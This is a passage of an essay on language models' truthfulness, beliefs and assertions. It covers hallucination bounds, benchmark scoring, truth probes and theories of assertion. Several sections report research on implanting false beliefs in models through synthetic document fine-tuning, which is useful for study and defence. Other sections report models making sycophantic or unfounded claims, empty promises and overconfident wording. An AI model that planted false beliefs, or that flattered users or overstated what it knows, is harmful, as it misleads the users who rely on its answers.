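To prove this, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction f of the errors. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so together they get more than f. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a fraction m of the training text. If δ is small, the model must give about m of its probability to statements below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid statements, and the rest goes to errors. The model therefore generates errors with a probability of at least about f + m, minus |V|/|E| and δ. Each kind of mistake affects half of the test, so c is (f + m)/2, and f + m is 2c.

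For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Then f is 0, m is 1 and c is ½, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364. The model's actual error rate is 1 − 1/365.

Training on prediction tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling down all their probabilities would reduce its loss. A system that answered a few questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of what people write.

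A statement can be "valid" in this proof without being true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no semantic notion of truth. In that version, a fact is whatever the source of the documents supports, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but because they assume that the training text is free of errors, their bound applies equally to statements the text does not support. The theorem explains why models depart from their training text, but it does not explain why they repeat errors in it.

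### Facts that appear once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how many facts a text leaves out by counting those that appear in it only once. If many of the birthdays in a large text appear exactly once, the text probably leaves out many more.

Suppose a text gives people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The *singleton rate* is then 0.2, and about a fifth of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays are new to the model. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least

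s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, N the number of mentions and K the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 364 wrong dates for each person, this comes to about 0.18 if δ is zero. The model may well have memorised the 20 million dates that it encountered once. They matter because they indicate how many it never encountered.

### Rewards for guessing

Developers could fine-tune a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages 0.1 points per question by guessing and none by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

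They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80 per cent sure expects to lose a point by answering, so it does better to abstain.

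Figures that OpenAI published in September 2025 show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. A test that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini slightly higher. A test that also deducted a point for each mistake would give o4-mini −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4 per hundred questions. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that a model can become much more truthful without learning more facts.

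Models do better when they only have to judge a statement they are given. Nature Asia reports a study in which James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Newer models, of GPT-4o's generation, correctly judged 91.1 per cent of true statements and 91.5 per cent of false ones. For older models, the figures were 84.8 and 71.5 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on such a test, whereas a random guess at a birthday is almost always wrong.

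### Training a model on a falsehood

Some of the mistakes in real text are consistent with one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) studies such errors in a controlled setting and finds that the training objective does not filter them out. We should expect this, since a model can learn to predict either of two coherent stories about Australia.

Researchers have also implanted falsehoods in models to test how far the models will reason from them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. In this method, one language model describes a world in which the falsehood is true, then writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers then train a second model to predict these documents. In one case, the documents gave the standard temperature for baking cakes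 as 450°F instead of 350°F. The main experiments implanted 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each.

The resulting models reasoned from their falsehoods as well as repeating them. Asked to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, the cake model assumed in its reasoning that ovens run at 450°F. The models generally kept to their falsehoods through four turns of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. They also relied on them as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the synthetic documents were in English. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, it changed sides in at most 10 per cent of cases.

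Models trained on paraphrases of a single description gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on varied documents, but were much less likely to use it in related reasoning. Shi's fine-tuned models similarly learned to state a new fact without drawing its consequences. Training on varied documents apparently teaches a model more of a sentence's inferential role.

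Falsehoods that conflict with much basic knowledge were harder to implant. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems and to estimate the chances of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every falsehood. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, and put the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They tested the model on claims that were not in its training. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and a test question asked for the highest national capital in North America. They counted a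 response only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source.

On simple questions, the share of such responses was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The model gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models trained on a single falsehood. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went along with the claims about 90 per cent of the time after training on 1,000 or more, but it usually mentioned the prompt, so its share of such responses never exceeded 0.2. It seems to have learned to reason from the prompt's content rather than to believe it.

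A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, measures how an implanted falsehood affects related statements. These are the average probabilities of truth that a probe gave for Llama 3 8B, before and after training:

| Implanted claim | The claim itself | Statements it supports | Negations of those statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |
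| Cake batter should contain frozen butter, and similar bad advice | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |

Only the first claim clearly spread to its neighbours. The model was much smaller than the one Slocum and colleagues mainly used, and each group had only 20 statements, so the post doesn't overturn their results. But it suggests that an implanted claim can look firmly established while much of its inferential role is missing.

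The best candidates for false claims with an intact inferential role are claims about events from after a model's training text ends. One of the implanted claims was that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. This was false because Indonesia joined that month. Nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted the claim, so it could acquire almost any inferential connection that a true report would have.

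The least plausible falsehoods were the hardest to implant, and a defender of inferential role could take this as evidence that coherence with everything else a model has learned protects it from error. Coherence does protect it, but only because most of what the model has learned about gravity is true. If the rest of the text had also described an inverse cube law, coherence would have protected the mistake.

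### Searching for beliefs by consistency

A model that reasons from a falsehood may believe it or may be playing along, and researchers have looked inside models to find out which. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method called *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. Each question appears once with the answer "Yes", written x⁺, and once with "No", written x⁻. The probe gives each version a number p between 0 and 1, and training makes the average of this quantity small:

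L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared difference is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term penalises a probe that avoids the question by giving 0.5 to everything. For the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", three possible probes would have these losses:

| p for "Yes" | p for "No" | Loss |
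|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The loss is the same for a probe that gets every answer right and one that gets every answer wrong. Burns and colleagues knew this, and a little extra information is enough to tell which end of the scale is "true". Many things other than truth are also consistent, which is a bigger problem.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the method's conditions. Suppose Alice has an answer to every question. Let h(q) be 1 if she would say "Yes" to question q and 0 if she would say "No", and define a probe by

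p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two numbers are 1 and 0 if Alice would say "Yes", and 0 and 1 if she would say "No". Either way they add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is exactly zero. This holds whether or not Alice is right, so a probe for her opinion fits the conditions perfectly even if she thinks Sydney is the capital. Consistency alone doesn't determine truth here, much as the rules of classical logic didn't in Carnap's problem.

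The proof allows any function from questions to answers, but a real probe can detect only what a model's activations encode in a simple way. The proof therefore doesn't show that the method would pick out Alice's opinion in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in experiments, where the method found whichever feature was most prominent. When they added Alice's opinion to film reviews, the method tended to detect her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. They expect that other methods that don't use labels will also have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from what a character it is simulating would say.

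### Probes trained on labelled statements

Researchers can train the probe on statements labelled true or false. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this with simple statements such as "Ajmer is in India". Their simplest probe uses a direction θ, which is the average of the activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. It gives a statement with activations a the probability σ(θ · a) of being true, where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This probe worked on new kinds of statement at least as well as a more elaborate method. Shifting a model's activations along θ also changed whether the model classified statements as true, so the model seems to use this information.

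*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a toy world to offer an explanation of why a system trained to predict text would keep track of truth. Every text in this world contains two statements, which are either both reliable or both corrupted by random errors. This reflects the fact that people who are careless about one fact tend to be careless about others. A model that detects an error in the first statement can predict the second one better by assigning less probability to the right answer.

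This is a plausible reason for a text-only model to represent something like truth, but it depends on the errors being random. In the toy world, the true answer is also the usual one. If most writers made the same mistake about Sydney, a model could predict them best by tracking whether a writer agrees with the majority.

Negation shows how easily a probe can learn something other than truth. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on statements without "not" failed on statements with it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that this failure depends on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe that was almost perfect on ordinary statements ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards, with false ones above true ones. The problem was gone by the middle layers.

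Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) suggested that two directions are involved. On their account, the activations for a statement are roughly

a = μ + τ g + τ n r,

where μ is an average, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. The direction g represents truth. The product τn is 1 for both "Canberra is in Australia" and "Canberra is not in Australia", so r represents something more like whether the city and the country belong together. If all the training statements lack "not", n is always 1 and the probe learns g + r. Its score for a negated statement, measured from the average, is then τ(|g|² − |r|²), which has the wrong sign whenever r is longer than g. That would explain the reversal in the early layers, where a model may have registered that "Canberra" goes with "Australia" but not yet taken account of "not".

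Researchers can avoid this by including negated statements in the training data, as *Social Priors* (2026) does. It applies a probe to models fine-tuned on four rival descriptions of the world. If the probe detects what a model accepts, negating a claim should lower its score if the claim comes from that model's own world and raise it if the claim comes from one of the other three. This is a good check because a probe that detected only familiar subjects would score a claim and its negation alike.

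*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes also often transfer poorly from one kind of truth to another. It compares five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on all five did well, so models seem to have some directions that represent truth in general and others that work only for particular kinds. Including fictional truths is awkward because "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true only in the stories. A probe that counts it as true is detecting something broader than agreement with the facts.

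That broader property might be coherence or likelihood, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges about its own probes. But there is some evidence that the truth probe doesn't merely detect what somebody might plausibly say. Another probe, which separated statements people of a past era believed from statements they would have rejected, used a direction almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. We would expect the two directions to overlap more if the truth probe detected only plausibility.

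### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that are useful for judging all this evidence. They say an internal state should meet each standard to some degree before we call it a representation of belief.

| Standard | What it requires | How truth probes do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | Very well on simple facts |
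| Coherence | Its verdicts on related statements fit together | Badly on negation in early layers, well in middle ones |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Partly, since general and narrow directions coexist |
| Use | The model relies on it when it produces an answer | Shifting it changes judgements of truth |

Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that an internal structure represents a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent. They also accept that on some views of belief, including those based only on behaviour, a model could have a belief without representing it internally. On such a view, the model could have the belief even if every probe failed to find it.

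A model whose beliefs are mostly accurate can still have a false one. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to models implanted with false claims, including one about the best temperature for baking cakes. Except for the most implausible claims, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Cakes still bake best at 350°F, so the probes were detecting how the model represented the claim, not whether it was true.

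Even this may not be belief. The same probes gave similar results for models that had only received a persuasive prompt, and those models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probes may therefore detect what a model is treating as true for the moment.

Slocum and colleagues also tried to find a direction that would expose implanted falsehoods. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate true from false on every subject but one, then tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false reports of events after the model's training text ended and three of the five about events shortly before. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have relied on traces of these, so their successes don't establish that the model itself believed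 the claims were false.

Labelled statements can't settle whether a probe detects truth or only what people generally accept. Researchers label "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true because they accept it, as do most of the people who wrote the training text. The two kinds of probe would give different results only on statements that people are generally wrong about, and the researchers' labels for those statements would be wrong too.

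## Whether a model's outputs count as assertions

A chatbot might refer to Sydney, represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true and output that sentence without asserting it, just as an actor can believe a line and say it on stage without claiming anything. Poibeau argues that even if models refer, their factuality remains an open question because their answers can be unstable. Suppose a chatbot asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" in one conversation and "Sydney" in the next. If both names refer, one answer is true and the other false. But we can hold a person to what they assert, and we still don't know which of these answers, if either, we can hold the chatbot to.

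### Rules for asserting

Philosophers disagree about what a speaker needs to assert something properly. A simple rule is to assert only what you believe. Timothy Williamson defends the stricter rule that you must assert only what you know. Much of the evidence for his rule comes from ordinary conversation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains. If Ann says that Canberra is inland, Ben can ask "How do you know?", and Ann can't reply that she never claimed to know. Many people also think it wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket will lose, even if the lottery is so large that it almost certainly will. By that standard, the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose is too lenient, since a model that answered whenever its confidence was above 0.9 would tell every ticket-holder that they will lose.

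Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects Williamson's rule and requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts. One of her examples is a teacher who knows the evidence for evolution is strong and teaches the theory to her pupils, although her religion prevents her from believing it. If Lackey is right, a speaker can assert something properly without believing it. The example gives only limited support to the view that a model without beliefs can make assertions, because the teacher appreciates how strong the evidence is.

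The rules give different verdicts on a chatbot that says Sydney is the capital of Australia:

| Rule | Does the chatbot break it? |
|---|---|
| Assert only what you believe | Only if it doesn't believe that Sydney is the capital |
| Assert only what you know | Yes, because nobody can know something false |
| Assert only what it is reasonable for you to believe | Yes, if most of its training text said Canberra; perhaps not, if developers trained it on thousands of documents that said Sydney |
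| Defend or withdraw what you assert when challenged | Not by making the statement, only by responding badly to a challenge |

An utterance can break a rule of assertion and still be an assertion. Liars, for example, break the rule that speakers should believe what they assert. A parrot that squawks "Sydney is the capital" breaks no rule of assertion, because the rules don't apply to it. Williamson compares assertion to a game, which is defined by its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* questions this comparison. Moving a king and a rook counts as castling only if the rules of chess are in force, and people can put those rules in force by deciding to play chess. Nobody seems to have decided that a rule of assertion is in force, and philosophers don't agree on what the rule is. If each speaker followed a private rule, we would expect people to misinterpret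 one another much more than they do.

Other accounts define assertion by the commitments a speaker takes on. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) compares two of them. On the account associated with Charles Sanders Peirce, speakers make themselves liable if what they say is false, while on Brandom's they become obliged to defend the claim when someone challenges it. Shapiro finds Brandom's account easier to defend.

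Designers of software agents have already had to choose whether to define assertion by belief or by commitment. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard language for messages between programs, in which an agent could "inform" another of a claim only if it believed the claim. Nobody could check from outside whether the agent believed it, so some later versions defined informing by the public commitment it created.

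### The thermometer with a complaints button

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for being able to assert. A system's outputs must have a descriptive function, roughly the job of giving correct information, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think a base model doesn't meet the first condition, because it has only learned to predict text. A chatbot fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but they argue that nobody can sanction the chatbot.

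Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024) explains what Butlin and Viebahn mean by a sanction. People must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. We do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and raters' opinions of its credibility shape its behaviour during fine-tuning. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so they doubt that losing credibility could be bad for a chatbot.

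They defend this last requirement with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. People track its credibility and it responds to their complaints, yet it doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees. But besides lacking interests, the thermometer can't explain a reading or defend it against an objection. Williams and Bayne think that if it had these abilities, it would be less obvious that it asserted nothing. People with nothing to lose can also make assertions, as when a dying man who no longer cares about his reputation tells his family where he hid the money.

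Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models can't yet perform speech acts, the things people do by saying something. Williams and Bayne cite him for the objections that models have no intentions and no interests of their own. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that speech acts require understanding other minds, that this requires understanding causal relations, and that models can't understand causal relations. That last premise is hard to accept now that models debug software by changing one thing at a time and observing the result.

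### "Zoo!"

Williams and Bayne take the objections seriously but also see a strong case that chatbots assert. Chatbots appear to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and telling stories. We object to a falsehood in a chatbot's answer but not in its story. Chatbots also usually explain and defend what they have said, and retract it if someone shows that it is unsupported.

Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are *proto-asserters*, and compare them to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" The toddler seems to be telling us something, but may only partly understand the word and has little idea of what listeners know or of the norms for making claims. They think that people learn to assert gradually, as they learn to walk, and that chatbots have some of the same ingredients. They point to states that resemble beliefs, and to work by Todd and colleagues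 (2023), who found internal states that could trigger or interrupt a task, such as naming a country's capital. These states guide what a model does, which is part of what intentions do for people.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees. For example, someone has either placed a bet or not. Williams and Bayne could accept this about each act and still say that the ability to perform such acts develops gradually, but that would leave open whether the chatbot's sentence about Sydney was an assertion. Adults correct a toddler who says something false and don't hold it against the child. But a user who has lost money by relying on a chatbot wants to know whether anyone is answerable for what it said.

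Cappelen and Dever would rather change the theory of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they sort theories by whether they define assertion by its norms, causes, effects or commitments, and suggest removing from them whatever is specific to humans. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever haven't produced such a theory or shown that it would be better than existing ones.

### Speaking for a company

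Perhaps a chatbot's developer asserts things through the chatbot. Philip Nickel proposed a view of this kind in 2013, using the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is making the request, even though his daughter speaks for him. Similarly, when a chatbot tells a user that Sydney is the capital, the developer would be making the assertion.

But the father chose what to ask for, whereas nobody at the company chose or has read the sentence about Sydney. Green and Michel describe a better case, a police department that adopts in advance whatever fines its AI system issues. A developer that warns users about mistakes, however, has plainly not endorsed everything its chatbot says.

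Butlin and Viebahn raise a problem even for the police department case. Someone who reads out a prepared statement only conveys another person's assertion. A press officer who answers questions freely makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and we can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it is more like the press officer and must meet the same conditions she does in order to assert anything. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also thinks that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody responsible for some of their statements. To avoid this, Löhr thinks we must either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them.

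Courts can hold a company responsible for its chatbot's output without deciding whether that output is an assertion. Someone can be liable for a statement without having asserted it, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's refund policy, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

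### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning, and that we treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is supposed to imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. A chatbot is a similar prop, which we imagine to be a character who can talk. On this view, if a chatbot outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the character asserts this within the game, but nobody has actually asserted it.

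We can learn about the world from such games. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks we learn from chatbots much the same way, as when Siri answers "Ouagadougou" to a question about the capital of Burkina Faso. He also uses the view to defend the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. She asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while she talked to the program, and he thought users like her were deluded. Mallory thinks she could have been imagining a conversation while knowing that ELIZA was a program.

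Mallory's pretence account is plausible for ELIZA, but someone who books a flight because of a chatbot's answer doesn't seem to be pretending. Mallory could reply that the traveller is pretending only about the speaker, and really believes what they have learned. Mallory also sees no deep difference between a chatbot's ability to assert and a calculator's, only that the chatbot is a better prop. Williams and Bayne object that this ignores how much more a chatbot can do.

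Mallory's premise that the outputs are meaningless also creates a problem for criticising them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that people who criticise what chatbots say need it to be meaningful. On Mallory's view, even the complaint that a chatbot has misled someone about Sydney would seem to be part of the game.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the idea that models only make "quasi-assertions", because they lack the intentions that assertion requires. It replies that this may make no difference to how we learn from them. A passenger can learn from an airport loudspeaker that a flight is late, whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. The paper suggests that the difference lies in the respect we owe to cooperative speakers but not to present models. For example, Ben might insult Ann by checking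 everything she tells him, but he can't insult a chatbot that way.

### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that language models are designed to sound convincing, not to represent the world accurately. They therefore classify the models' false statements as "bullshit" rather than lies or hallucinations. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for what people say when they don't care whether it is true, whereas liars have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. A blog post on neonvagabond.xyz, *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, accepts the paper's description of how models work but replies that a technology can be useful without being perfectly reliable.

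Fine-tuned models allow a better reply. GPT-5-thinking-mini often declined to answer OpenAI's short factual questions, and a speaker who didn't care about being right would have no reason to do that. So the model isn't simply producing the most convincing answer to every question.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) blames fine-tuning itself, because people reward answers they like. Its example is a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. By asserting this, the model presents itself as being in a position to know. The criticism is fair for such cases, since the model could have answered that it had no calendar. But it depends on the model asserting something, or coming close to it. A program that prints random sentences is also indifferent to truth, but the criticism doesn't apply to it because it asserts nothing.

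A model can also overstate its case by the way it writes. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study counts rhetorical devices, such as runs of three parallel phrases, and compares them with signs that a claim rests on identifiable evidence, such as "some studies suggest". It separately counts phrases that sound hesitant without indicating what is uncertain. The models used runs of three at nearly twice the experts' rate and these hesitant phrases at twice the human rate. The gap between rhetoric and signs of evidence was also larger in the models' texts than in those of either human group.

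Bakhshi's measure concerns wording, and a claim can be well supported without a hedge. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" doesn't need "some studies suggest" in front of it. The prompts also asked the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have produced some of the empty hesitation. Still, the results are a reason not to judge how well supported a model's claim is by how confident it sounds.

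### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore observed in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that speakers who assert the first half represent themselves as believing it, and then deny that they do. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the words aloud. Zheng, Cao and colleagues used this difference in *Assertion and Belief* (2026) to test whether language models distinguish asserting a sentence from merely saying it.

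One study tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models with up to 36 billion parameters. It took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and added one of three endings: "but I don't believe that", as in Moore's paradox, "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models were asked to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and to judge whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the Moore sentences less often than those ending "but that's okay" and more often than the contradictions ending "but it isn't", as people do. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make the models accept them more often.

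The researchers then changed the scenario so that a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." When the models could reason before answering, their acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points. In the same classroom, acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 points, and acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half wasn't on the worksheet, fell by 4 points. For most of the models, then, the verdict depended on whether Robin was asserting the first half of the sentence.

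Zheng and colleagues also tried to find out which rule of assertion the models attributed to Robin. They described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. Two of the rules they considered differ on what she may say when she has good evidence for something she doesn't believe, such as that a glass skywalk is safe. The table shows when each rule allows her to say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is."

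| Robin's situation | Assert only what you believe | Assert only what your evidence justifies |
|---|---|---|
| She has no evidence and no opinion | No | No |
| Her evidence shows that it is safe, but she believes it isn't | No | Yes |
| She is reading the first half aloud | Yes, since she isn't asserting it | Yes, since she isn't asserting it |

The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models mostly fitted the belief rule. They predicted that Robin would say the skywalk was *not* safe, despite her evidence that it was. The K2 models fitted both rules about equally when they reasoned first.

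A listener who understands Robin should be able to apply the same rule in reverse. Let S(u | s) be the probability that she says u in situation s, and P(s) the probability of that situation before she speaks. After hearing u, the listener's probability for the situation should be

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S(u | s).

If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, S is zero, so L must be zero too, however common the situation is. The models often broke this rule. Many judged that Robin wouldn't say the sentence on the skywalk, but when told that she had said it, they judged that she might be there. When the models reasoned first, they readmitted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they had excluded, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2 to 34 per cent.

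The models' written reasoning suggests why. When there was no context, the models rejected the sentence in 70 per cent of samples by applying a rule they had already learned, such as that sincere assertion implies belief. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. That may be too strong, since the models changed their verdict on the same sentence when Robin was reading. People may also be inconsistent, but the researchers compared them with the models only on the simpler judgements.

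Keeping track of assertions also requires a model to separate what someone believes from what is true. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025). If a user says she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether she believes it, the right answer is yes. The models often failed to acknowledge such false beliefs. A person who made the same mistake couldn't keep track of what other speakers had committed themselves to. The models tested are now old, however.

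Grasping a rule is different from being bound by it. A spectator can spot an illegal chess move without playing, and the models in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were judging Robin's statements, not being held responsible for their own. Following the rule wouldn't show that a model is bound by it either, since an ordinary thermometer always displays the temperature it registers and isn't bound by the rule. Liars break the rule but are still bound by it, because other people can hold the lie against them.

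### Standing by a claim

To be answerable for saying that Sydney is the capital, a chatbot would have to keep to the claim until it had a reason to give it up, and then withdraw it. Models have failed at both. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time when challenged with questions like "Are you sure?", which give no evidence against the answer or for it. Slocum and colleagues' models, however, mostly kept to their implanted falsehoods despite good objections. A fair test would present the same claim with good and bad objections and measure whether the model responds differently. It should also check whether the model gives up whatever depended on the claim, which Muhammad's single conversation with Claude was too small to establish.

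A commitment also has to last beyond the reply that creates it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that a system cannot carry out, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. Four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of responses when they had no suitable tool and had not been told this. A frontier model failed in 4.4 per cent, because it tended to defer or ask questions instead.

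On Brandom's account, an assertion obliges the speaker to give reasons for it if asked, even at a later time. A chatbot that keeps no record of a conversation can do this later only if the user shows it what it said. Even then, it is unclear who made the claim. If the speaker is the model, it may constantly have incompatible commitments, for example by telling one user that Australia's capital is Canberra and another that it is Sydney. If each conversation is a separate speaker, most of those conflicts disappear, but each speaker exists only until its conversation ends.

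Sanctions have a clearer target. Users who catch a chatbot in a mistake can switch to a competitor, which harms the company, and it can then retrain the model. Together, the company and the chatbot meet all three of Butlin and Viebahn's conditions for a sanction. But the company has the interests, while the chatbot produces the claim and any reasons for it. If an assertion needs a single speaker who does both, then nobody has asserted that Sydney is the capital of Australia when a chatbot says so, even though the sentence is false and someone may be sanctioned for it.
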